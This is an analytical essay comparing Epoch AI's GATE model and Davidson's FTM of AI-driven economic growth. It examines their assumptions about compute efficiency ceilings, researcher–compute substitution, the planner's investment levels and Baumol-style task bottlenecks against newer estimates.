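Epoch AI sets the hardware ceiling at 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting level. The calculation starts from the greatest energy efficiency that current chip technology could plausibly reach, assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, and spreads the cost over ten years of use. It seems to contain an error, because *GATE* works out the energy limit for 4-bit arithmetic and converts it to the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, but then uses the 4-bit number in the final formula. Using the 16-bit number would lower the ceiling by a factor of about 17, to a level still within GATE's range of 10^21 to 10^25.

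For software, the default ceiling is 10^4 times the efficiency of early 2025. (The paper has 10^4 in its table and 10^5 in the accompanying explanation.) Epoch AI calls this number "highly speculative" and offers three arguments about its size:

- A theoretical minimum for the size of an image-recognition network suggests that researchers could train a leading one with ten orders of magnitude less compute.
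- If AI could learn with as little computation as a person's brain does in 30 years, training it for all cognitive work would take 12 orders of magnitude less compute than Davidson's median.
- Algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014, and another four seem more likely than not.

The default matches the third argument, which is a cautious forecast of further progress and includes no reason for progress to stop there. The other two are closer to arguments about limits, and they imply a ceiling millions of times higher. The choice of ceiling affects growth long before efficiency gets near it. After a 100-fold gain, a ceiling of 10^4 halves the growth rate, while a ceiling of 10^12, the top of the documentation's range, lowers it by only a sixth.

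A single ceiling also leaves out limits on individual parts of AI development. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute. If one improves until it needs almost no compute and the other does not improve, total efficiency only doubles. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to speed up some parts of model training more than others, which could produce bursts of progress that stall when the slower parts become the bottleneck. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

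### Researchers or compute

GATE's formula has one input, money, so it does not distinguish between hiring researchers and giving them computers. The distinction matters if AI makes researchers plentiful while chips stay scarce, because AI developers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. More researchers might need less compute if they choose and design experiments better, or they might just wait for the same chips.

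Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and if it is below 1, the scarce input holds back research. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so the companies should have shifted strongly towards compute if the two are good substitutes.

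Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, at 2.58, well within the range where AI researchers could make up for scarce compute. But a realistic experiment needs more compute as the leading models grow. When they accounted for this by using the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because progress would then also keep accelerating with a constant number of human researchers.

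Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. For the second estimate, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the near-perfect fit is unsurprising.

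Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate with a very different ratio, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio that was the same every year would not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but a change in the ratio over time would.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines researchers, experimental compute and AI labour into one measure of research effort, weighted by what companies spend on each. Researcher numbers and compute have each grown about threefold a year, and algorithms have improved about threefold a year as well. The return to research is therefore about 1, between GATE's two versions. (This is again a division of growth rates.)

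Cunningham and colleagues then estimated that AI must make research about 15% more productive for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for progress to accelerate without growth in outside inputs. Staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, or 9% per point when compounded. By these figures, the feedback is too weak to accelerate progress without that growth, though it is getting stronger.

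Small changes to the inputs would overturn that conclusion. The most recent estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. METR (2026) compares it with a separate survey that found gains of around twofold, and warns against relying on either. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

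Research inputs have also changed quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates that rely on 2024 data may therefore be out of date.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology that GATE's formula does not separate. Better technology can give more AI research per unit of compute, or it can reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. Getting more AI research per unit of compute has a limited effect while some tasks still need people. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it cannot settle the dispute about those shortages.

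### Gains that depend on scale

GATE applies the same efficiency multiplier to small and large training runs, but Gundlach and colleagues (2025, reported by Cunningham and colleagues) found that efficiency gains have depended on scale. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, efficiency rose about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. This finding is consistent with the comparison of transformers and LSTMs in the review of Davidson's report.

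In an extreme version, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and then have no effect until somebody builds larger computers. A sudden, large increase in AI research would then run out of useful things to discover for the available chips. In GATE, by contrast, software can keep improving when hardware investment stalls.

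A more optimistic explanation of the same data is that developers expected compute to grow, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at their existing scale. It is hard to tell from past data whether the gains depend on scale because of how algorithms work or because of what researchers chose to look for. Until someone can tell, simulations in which software improves rapidly on a fixed stock of chips deserve more doubt than those in which both grow together.

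### The assumed rates against newer estimates

GATE's starting rate for software, 70% a year, is deliberately low. Epoch AI cites an estimate that efficiency in language models doubled every eight months, but chose a doubling time of 16 months because progress towards automating all work is probably slower than progress on particular benchmarks. Most of the estimates in the table below are higher, and all except GATE's own come from Cunningham and colleagues. The last column shows how long software would take to reach GATE's ceiling of 10^4 at a constant rate.

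| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale (2025) | 1.5 times | 23 |
| GATE default | 1.7 times | 17 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale (2025) | 2.5 times | 10 |
| Pretraining overall (2024) | 3 times | 8 |
| All stages of development (2025) | 3.5 times | 7 |
| All stages of development (2026) | 10 times | 4 |

Another measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms had cut that time 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

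The choice of rate matters even over two years, in which software becomes about three times more efficient at GATE's rate and 100 times more efficient at the highest estimate, tenfold a year. The difference is 1.5 orders of magnitude, about a quarter of GATE's default FLOP gap. If the highest estimate is right and applies to economically useful work in general, GATE's default software progress is much too slow at the start, and its ceiling will soon be too low. But that estimate is one of the least secure, because compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

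Capabilities are a less direct indication of how fast algorithms are improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, accounted for the acceleration. Some of that gain can come from using more compute on each answer, which GATE counts as inference, separately from software efficiency. Faster progress in capabilities therefore doesn't by itself show that algorithms are improving faster.

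GATE assumes that computation per dollar of hardware grows 27.5% a year. The total capacity of the world's AI chips has been growing much faster, about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If chips improve at GATE's rate, most of that growth comes from buying more chips.

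## How the simulations decide on compute investment and its use

The FTM and GATE differ most in how they set the number of chips the world buys. Investment in the FTM grows at preset rates, so it builds up over years. GATE's all-knowing planner invests a fifth or more of world output in AI at the start.

### Spending rules in the FTM

In the FTM, spending on AI starts to grow faster once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake-up". In the full text of his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, he described the growth rates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He thought AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output well before it could do all cognitive work, while spending on AI was then only tens of billions. Once governments and large companies realised this, he expected them to increase investment about as fast as production allowed.

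To estimate how fast chip production could grow, he looked at roughly comparable cases. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had grown at 14% to 29% a year. Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45%. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, which would mean growth of 14% to 35% if the number of factories doubled in that time. Davidson settled on 22%. (These are continuous rates. With compounding, 22% comes to about 25% a year.)

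After wake-up, spending on hardware research grows by about 19% a year, compared with 4% to 5% before, and spending on software research grows by about 28%. Spending on the largest training run grows fastest, because developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to it. Davidson's summary implies that this share rises tenfold in three years, but the estimate behind it was tenfold in two. At the slower rate, spending on the largest run initially grows 2.6-fold a year. Once the run uses 10% of the world's compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

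The FTM caps spending on hardware research at 3% of GWP and spending on chips at 10%, although Davidson's justification for the second cap refers to 30%. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the FTM usually reaches full automation of cognitive work before chip spending reaches 10%.

Davidson worried that these rules made the FTM too cautious. Chip efficiency depends on all the research done so far, so when yearly spending starts to grow faster, efficiency takes more than ten years to reach its new growth rate. If companies doubled their research budgets at once, the gains would come sooner. The default rates also leave out a scenario he considered possible, in which one company buys most of a year's output from TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and makes the largest training run 100 times bigger. That could happen only if earlier runs had used a small share of the world's chips. He noted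 that scaling up early would therefore make a later jump less likely.

### The planner in GATE

GATE has no wake-up date, because its planner knows from the start how much compute it will take to automate each task. As *GATE* sets out, the planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the available compute between training and inference. The aim is to make people as well off as possible over all future years, where the benefit from consumption of c per person is

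u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

The planner discounts later years at 5% a year. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth about 28 times less to someone who consumes ten times as much (10^1.45 ≈ 28). This favors consuming more now, since people will be much richer later. The planner still invests heavily because the returns to automation are so large.

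To find the best plan, a computer starts with a guess for every choice in every year, then repeatedly adjusts them all to raise total welfare. The plan covers 160 simulated years so that the end of the calculation does not distort the 80 years that users see.

The modellers chose a planner partly because its decisions are easier to compute and partly to avoid taking a position on how AI companies compete. They think the planner's decisions could still be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive, except that private companies would do less research than the planner because others share in the benefits.

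In the FTM, AI has to become useful before spending speeds up, but GATE's planner spends first because it has full foresight. According to the launch announcement for *GATE*, the planner diverts money from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centres while AI is still producing little of value, because automating sooner is worth so much.

### Training or inference

Training is a fixed cost, while inference is a running cost that rises with the number of digital workers. Because more inference can partly make up for less training, the best mix of the two depends on how many workers the economy needs for a task.

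Take the hardest task in GATE. A fully trained model needs 10^24 FLOP a year to replace one worker, while a model with a tenth of the training needs 100 times as much, or 10^26. Extending the training run to the full 10^36.5 FLOP takes about 2.8×10^36 FLOP, once. The extra training therefore pays for itself after about 29 billion worker-years, or eight years' work by the world's entire labour force of 3.6 billion. If the economy needs only a few million digital workers for this task, it is much cheaper to keep the smaller model and run it harder. With hundreds of billions of them, the larger model soon saves compute. (It also makes slightly easier tasks cheaper, which lowers the break-even point.)

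In his review, published by Epoch AI, Golub asked for a clearer explanation of this trade-off. AI companies usually charge the most per token (a word or part of a word) for their largest models, but in GATE a larger model can do a difficult task more cheaply. He wondered whether the modellers meant that larger models need fewer tokens because they solve problems more directly, or whether the high prices partly pay for training.

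GATE sets the minimum inference compute for a task by the task's difficulty alone, and its formula has no term for tokens. Training a larger model therefore never raises the compute needed for an easy task. This is reasonable if companies use smaller models for easier work, as they do now.

The exchange rate between training and inference is less certain. The modellers took it from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which suggested that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute. GATE's default is two. If the true number is one, the maximum inference allowance can replace five orders of magnitude of training compute instead of two and a half, and AI can do every task with much smaller training runs.

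The exchange rate may not be constant either. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) models a developer who splits a fixed budget between training examples and repeated attempts at each problem. Up to a point, more training makes each additional attempt more useful, and the best plan puts more into training than a fixed exchange rate would suggest. Because the paper studies a simple linear model rather than a language model, it shows how GATE's assumption of a fixed rate could fail but not by how much.

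Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. Benzell praised the distinction between training and inference, which he had not seen other economists think hard about, but pointed out that it matters less when a planner always finds the best mix of the two. The distinction would be more useful in a model where companies could get the mix wrong, for instance by racing to train similar AI models.

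### What it costs to buy chips quickly

GATE limits how fast the planner can add chips by making them more expensive, not by delaying delivery. Let x be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The average price per unit is then the normal price multiplied by

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1)/(χ·a·x)

The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise and is 4 by default. The timescale a is two years by default, and a longer one makes fast expansion more expensive. With these defaults, adding half the existing stock in a year costs (2^4 − 1)/4 = 3.75 times the normal price per unit, and doubling the stock in a year costs (3^4 − 1)/8 = 10 times. Ordinary capital has a different formula, in which costs rise much less steeply.

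| Added in one year, as a share of the existing stock | Price per unit of compute (normal = 1) | Price per unit of ordinary capital (normal = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |

The premium applies even when the stock of compute isn't growing. GATE assumes that 30% of it is lost each year, based on how long graphics chips lasted in Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Replacing that 30% costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit.

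There is very little evidence for the exponent. The modellers used 2 for ordinary capital, reasoned that chip production is harder to expand, and assumed a value between 3 and 5. Over that range, doubling the stock costs 4.3 to 24 times the normal price. Data on 635 chip factories started between 1990 and 2020 give the timescale some support. Depending on the region, these factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. But building times do not measure how much more buyers pay when they are in a hurry. Golub called GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial.

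The formula seems too severe given GATE's starting numbers. The simulation begins with about 10^28 FLOP a year of compute for AI, and a dollar normally buys 10^18 FLOP a year, so the whole stock would cost only $10 billion at normal prices. Yet the modellers estimate that the world was already spending $200 billion a year on compute. Under the formula, $200 billion buys about 1.3 times the existing stock, at 16 times the normal price. This is partly because the modellers cut their estimate of the world's compute tenfold to allow for chips that AI cannot use in practice. Without that cut, the price would still be about four times normal.

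The formula also makes very high spending much less effective. With the same starting numbers, raising yearly chip spending from $200 billion to $11 trillion, or 10% of world output, buys only 3.4 times as many chips. In GATE, the rest of the money is lost. In a real shortage, much of the extra money would go to chip makers as profit, which they could spend or invest.

Davidson's FTM ignores price rises from higher demand and treats spending on compute as the number of chips. This simplification is workable in a model that fixes the growth of chip production directly, but it means the FTM cannot show what a rapid build-up would cost.

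### The $25 trillion result

Potlogea and Ho report that, even at these prices, GATE's planner does best by investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. This result drew the most objections. The launch announcement had given a figure of 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and called it unrealistic.

For comparison, the modellers put the world's total saving at about 27% of output. With their figures for capital and depreciation, replacing worn-out buildings, machines and other ordinary capital takes almost all of that saving. The planner could therefore put 24% of output into AI only by cutting consumption sharply, letting ordinary capital run down, or both. This share, which GATE reaches in the first year, is also well above the FTM's ceiling for chips and hardware research combined.

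Potlogea and Ho attribute the result to the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation. Early investment that brings full automation forward by even a few years can therefore be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

Two optional additions make the planner more cautious. The first makes the planner undervalue research, as a private company would if its rivals shared in the benefits. This barely changed investment in 2025. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks. With both switched on, investment fell from 24% of output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion.

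Undervaluing research has a small effect in GATE because progress there depends very weakly on spending. Potlogea and Ho set the adjustment to 10, so the planner counts only a tenth of each dollar spent on research. With λ at 0.14, a tenth of the spending still gives 72% of the growth in efficiency (0.1^0.14 = 0.72), so the planner treats research as only 28% less effective. A company that expected to keep only a tenth of the benefits would cut back much more. The adjustment also leaves out chip purchases, which can benefit others. The test therefore does little to rule out the possibility that investment is low because companies keep too little of the benefit.

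Actual spending was far lower. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and cites forecasts that it would roughly double in 2026. That is about 0.35% of world output in 2025 and 0.7% in 2026. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out other companies and most research, so the comparison is inexact. But GATE's default of about $25 trillion is 66 times the 2025 figure, and even the more cautious version is over 40 times as high. If spending doubled every year, it would reach $25 trillion in about 2031.

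Potlogea and Ho did not know why the gap was so large. They suggested several reasons besides the two they had tested:

- Investors may expect regulation to slow the use of AI, or governments to tax unusually high profits.
- Automating physical work may cost more than GATE assumes, because it requires robots.
- People may dislike unfamiliar risks, expect the future to resemble the past, or copy what other investors do.
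- GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

They still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they noted the need to weigh this against the harm AI development might do. The evidence is weak, because the planner invests so much on GATE's assumption that enough compute will automate every task, including physical ones, and also knows when this will happen. Investors don't know when it will happen, and many of them doubt that it will. The 66-fold gap between the model's investment and actual investment therefore gives more reason to doubt the model than the investors.

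The direction of GATE's prediction has held up better than its size. Companies have invested heavily in AI before earning much from it: the $380 billion compares with yearly revenue of around $20 billion at the leading AI companies, according to the AI Futures Project. This is a problem for the FTM's wake-up rule. By Davidson's own estimate, automating 6% of cognitive tasks would add about $3 trillion a year to world output. AI was nowhere near adding that much in 2025, yet spending was already growing faster than the FTM assumes even after wake-up. (Davidson did expect impressive demonstrations to wake investors up before AI produced trillions of dollars of value.)

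The FTM's 25% yearly growth in chip production might still be right in the long run. Davidson's estimate covers the whole chip industry, and he thought AI chip production was growing faster mainly because AI chips were displacing other chips. That cannot continue once AI chips make up most of the industry's output.

### Markets, rivals and lenders

GATE has no competing companies, and no prices, wages or interest rates to compare with market data. Golub pointed out that this is not necessarily a mistake, because private investors would make the same choices as the planner if markets covered everything investors care about and companies could charge for the full value of their research. He did not think these conditions held for AI research, and he recommended adding taxes, subsidies and other distortions to GATE to see how they change investment over time.

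Some of these distortions would raise investment. A company that hopes to dominate the market may overinvest early to secure later profits. Companies also do not pay for the damage that AI might do to other people, so Golub thought it was unclear whether they do less research than would be best for society. The launch version of GATE has a setting that makes the planner undervalue research, but none for races to dominate the market or for harm to others.

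*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models competition directly. AI companies buy compute to improve their models. Each model loses value as the frontier advances, so a company has to keep buying to hold its position. A company invests more than a planner would if the profit it takes from rivals exceeds the customer benefit it cannot charge for.

In the paper's basic case, companies invest too little, because some of their new customers come from free open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) rather than from a rival that loses profit. The size of the effect depends on how much of the rest of the market uses open-weight models. If a company has 20% of the market and open-weight models have another 20%, the effect is 25% (20 divided by 80), which is far too small to explain the gap between GATE and actual spending. Companies could invest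 too much if profit margins are unusually high or if they respond strategically to each other's plans.

Competition can also waste compute without changing total investment. GATE assumes a single largest training run with no duplicates, whereas real companies train similar models separately. Benzell suggested dividing GATE's training compute by five to represent five leading companies, but he guessed that this might delay progress by only about a year. His estimate seems right, since effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Fradkin thought that companies' inability to capture the full benefits of AI was probably a bigger problem than races.

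Benzell objected most strongly to having a single saver decide for the whole world. Real savers differ in age, wealth and country. If AI moved most income from workers to owners of capital, total saving would depend on whether those owners save more or less than workers. Governments also affect total saving by running deficits or funding large AI projects. He had advised Epoch AI to let users choose a saving rate, and he found it confusing to derive one from the planner's preferences. With a fixed saving rate, a user could see how much investment a scenario requires and judge whether it is plausible. But investment would no longer respond when AI became more profitable, and this response is one of GATE's main additions to the FTM.

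The planner also never has to borrow. A company that wants to spend more than it earns needs lenders or shareholders, and it can go bankrupt if AI pays off late. Wachter and Wachter include this risk in their model, in which sudden productivity booms occasionally raise output. They also work in the opposite direction from GATE, starting with the observed rise in investment, with projections through 2027, and estimating how large a boom would justify it. They find that it would take a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth by 2030, with AI making up 8% to 39% of the economy.

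This approach avoids GATE's impossible investment figures because it starts from what companies actually spend. But it assumes that those companies' expectations are accurate. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* identifies this as the central assumption and describes the results as an extrapolation from the beliefs that the companies' spending reveals. If the companies are too optimistic, the same spending could lead to bankruptcies instead of a boom.

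## How much unautomated tasks limit output

As long as some tasks need people, a shortage of workers for them can limit the whole economy's output, no matter how many chips it has. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and sceptics often cite it as a reason to doubt explosive growth.

If AI made medical diagnosis almost free, hospitals could treat more patients, but every patient needs nursing, and the number of nurses would barely grow. Nurses' pay would rise, diagnosis would shrink to a tiny part of each hospital's costs, and making it even cheaper would have little effect. The same can happen across an economy. Spending shifts towards work that technology improves slowly, and that work increasingly determines how fast the economy grows.

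### The ceiling on output

*GATE* sets the strength of this effect in its formula for T, the combined amount of all tasks:

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of task i that people and digital workers do, and the integral adds up all tasks from the easiest for AI (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1). The substitution parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In GATE, ρ must be negative, so σ is below 1 and tasks are complements.

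A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. A task in unlimited supply therefore adds almost nothing to the integral, so the tasks that people still do determine the total.

Suppose L workers start out spread evenly over all tasks, so that T = L. AI then takes over a share f of the tasks, with unlimited digital workers, and everybody moves to the remaining tasks. Each of those now has L/(1 − f) workers, and

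T = [(1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

This is a ceiling because no number of digital workers can raise T above it until AI can do another task. If people cannot change tasks, each remaining task keeps its original L workers, and the ceiling is only L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ).

GATE calculates output from T raised to the power 0.65 and capital raised to the power 0.35. Natural resources have no weight by default. The table gives the ceilings when AI automates a third of all tasks and ordinary capital stays the same.

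| ρ | σ | Work (T), people move | Work (T), people stay | Output, people move | Output, people stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (top of GATE's range) | 0.83 | 11.4 times | 7.6 times | 4.9 times | 3.7 times |
| −0.65 (default) | 0.61 | 2.8 times | 1.9 times | 1.95 times | 1.5 times |
| −5 (bottom of the range) | 0.17 | 1.6 times | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.05 times |

*GATE* gives a similar example, in which unlimited labour for a third of tasks raises "total output" by a factor of 2.25 at ρ = −0.5. That factor is the most T can rise if workers stay in their current tasks. With capital fixed, output would rise only by a factor of 1.7.

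The ceiling rises faster as automation advances. Each time AI halves the share of tasks left to people, the ceiling on T rises by the same factor, 5.8 at GATE's default. Going from 90% to 95% automation therefore raises the ceiling by the same factor as going from nothing to 50%. The next table gives the ceiling on output at higher levels of automation, again with people moving and capital fixed.

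| Tasks automated | σ = 0.61 (GATE's default) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 7.3 times | 4.8 times | 3.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 20 times | 8.5 times | 6 times |
| 95% | 140 times | 49 times | 16 times | 10 times |

Even with strong complementarity, an economy that automated 95% of its tasks could become much richer. How fast it would grow depends on how long the automation takes. A 16-fold rise in output over ten years is growth of 32% a year, but over 50 years it is less than 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the gains would be uneven over a long transition, because automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. Growth could therefore be modest for decades and still become explosive near the end.

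### Where GATE's elasticity comes from

GATE's default ρ of −0.65 comes from a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, who found long-run elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87 for the economy as a whole. The modellers converted both ends of that range to ρ and averaged them, though the average is actually −0.69, which makes little difference. They describe their wider range, from −5 to −0.2, as a loose allowance for uncertainty.

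Those estimates are for substitution between capital and labour, but GATE's ρ describes substitution between tasks. The capital–labour elasticity measures how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Part of that change comes from giving machines tasks that people used to do. GATE represents this part separately, as automation, so ρ should cover only how well more of one task makes up for less of another.

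Jones and Tonetti (2026) conclude in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the capital–labour elasticity is an upper bound on the task elasticity. If so, GATE's 0.61 is too high to be a central estimate. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that puts the capital–labour elasticity at about 0.3 on average, and newer papers that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. By their argument, the task elasticity could be below 0.3. With a third of tasks automated, using 0.3 instead of 0.61 reduces the possible gain in output from 95% to 46%.

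GATE also uses capital–labour elasticities well below 1 to set substitution between tasks, but its production function multiplies powers of T and capital, which fixes the elasticity between labour and capital at exactly 1. Once AI can do every task, output in GATE can therefore rise without limit even if capital stops growing.

The FTM does not have this problem. In a footnote to his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson wrote that unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. The formula gives this result if machines and cognitive labour each account for half of output and ρ is −0.5, since 0.5^(1/−0.5) = 4. Spread over five years, a fourfold gain would mean growth of 32% a year, after which the economy would need more machines or better technology to keep growing.

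There is little direct evidence on how easily tasks substitute for one another. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, which they trace to Humlum's 2019 estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates based on occupations are above 1, which would remove the ceiling that unautomated tasks place on output. But occupations are much broader than tasks, and tasks may be harder to substitute. A hospital may be able to manage with more nurses and fewer doctors, but it can't make up for a lack of anaesthetic by doing more stitching.

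Jones and Tonetti have some indirect evidence from computers. Since the 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has risen 50-million-fold and computing has become extremely cheap. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share of income rose. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. This is good evidence that computing and other inputs have been complements, but it does not give a precise value for σ, and it comes mostly from computers that could not do the work AI does now.

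### Growth when AI can do part of the work

In GATE, growth accelerates greatly well before full automation. Potlogea and Ho report that with the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when it can do 50% to 70%. They had expected complementarity to restrain growth more, and concluded that Baumol effects are "overrated". Growth usually still accelerated greatly with much stricter values of ρ.

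Another GATE run combined both cautious planner settings with workers who cannot change tasks. When AI could do 40% of tasks, growth was still 12% a year, about the peak rate of East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth became explosive around full automation.

The ceiling formula helps explain why the results are so robust. With GATE's default FLOP gap and the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute, automation rises from 30% to 45% in one year. The table shows how much the ceiling on output increases in that year.

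| σ | People move to other tasks | People stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 49% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 7% |
| 0.17 (bottom of GATE's range) | 21% | 3% |

If people can move between tasks, even the strictest ρ in GATE's range allows growth of about 20% a year, because AI keeps removing bottlenecks. This figure is calculated from the ceiling on output, not taken from a GATE run. Growth could be lower if there are too few chips to run all the digital workers, or higher if the economy also adds machines.

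Growth falls to normal rates only when tasks are strong complements and workers cannot move between them. Potlogea and Ho's cautious run does not seem to test this combination, since the settings they list for it do not include a change to ρ. Their conclusion that Baumol effects are overrated is therefore too broad. GATE shows only that these effects are weak if automation is very fast and workers can move between tasks.

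Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* reached a threshold similar to GATE's with a simpler calculation that covers only cognitive tasks. In his model, cognitive work receives about half of world income. If effective compute grows 100% a year, AI's contribution to growth is 0.5 × f × 100%, where f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI does. This contribution reaches 30% when f is 60%. Davidson noted that the calculation leaves out the Baumol effect. Including it raises the threshold, so the agreement with GATE is a coincidence and does not support either result.

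### How easily people change jobs

Moving all workers to the tasks AI doesn't do multiplies the ceiling on T by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI does. This factor is 1.5 when AI does a third of tasks and 10 when it does 90%, so assumptions about retraining matter more as automation advances.

*GATE* offers only two assumptions about labour mobility, perfect or none. It calls perfect mobility "relatively aggressive" and zero mobility "extremely conservative". It also cites studies of large economic shocks, which typically find that workers have considerable trouble moving between industries, occupations and regions. But over ten or twenty years, the workforce can also shift as older workers retire and young people train for the jobs that remain. Zero mobility is therefore a poor assumption over a generation, though it is reasonable for a single year.

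Korinek and colleagues model an intermediate case, in which cognitive workers who lose their jobs to AI have to search for new ones, mostly in other occupations. A software engineer, for example, may not easily become an electrician. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. This gap is the Baumol effect in wages, where the work AI cannot do becomes scarce and expensive.

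Output in that scenario is still 32% higher in 2030 than without AI. So these frictions, with an elasticity of 0.5, do not prevent the scenario's 15% growth.

### The weak-links argument

Aghion, Jones and Jones warned that essential work that is hard to improve could limit growth, but they allowed one exception: growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Jones and Tonetti develop the warning with data on past automation. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits output, just as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain.

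They begin with an extreme case in which AI does all the work that software does today, without limit and at no cost. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would rise by only about 2%. If AI took over cognitive work worth a third of GDP in the same way, the gain at their preferred elasticity of 0.3 would still be less than 20%.

These figures apply if the displaced workers stay idle. In the second example, labour receives two thirds of GDP, and AI takes over the work that earns half of that share. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining work and were as productive as the people already doing it, the same formula gives a gain of about 48%. That is much larger, though still modest for unlimited free cognitive labour. The number of machines is held fixed in both cases.

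In the historical part of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because productivity at that task then grows at the machines' faster rate. They estimate that if US firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improvements in machines at already automated tasks would have added little growth, because the tasks left to people would have held back output.

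The paper measures automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the important tasks in each industry and estimate what share machines did in different years. It calls this measurement "heroic", and its results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

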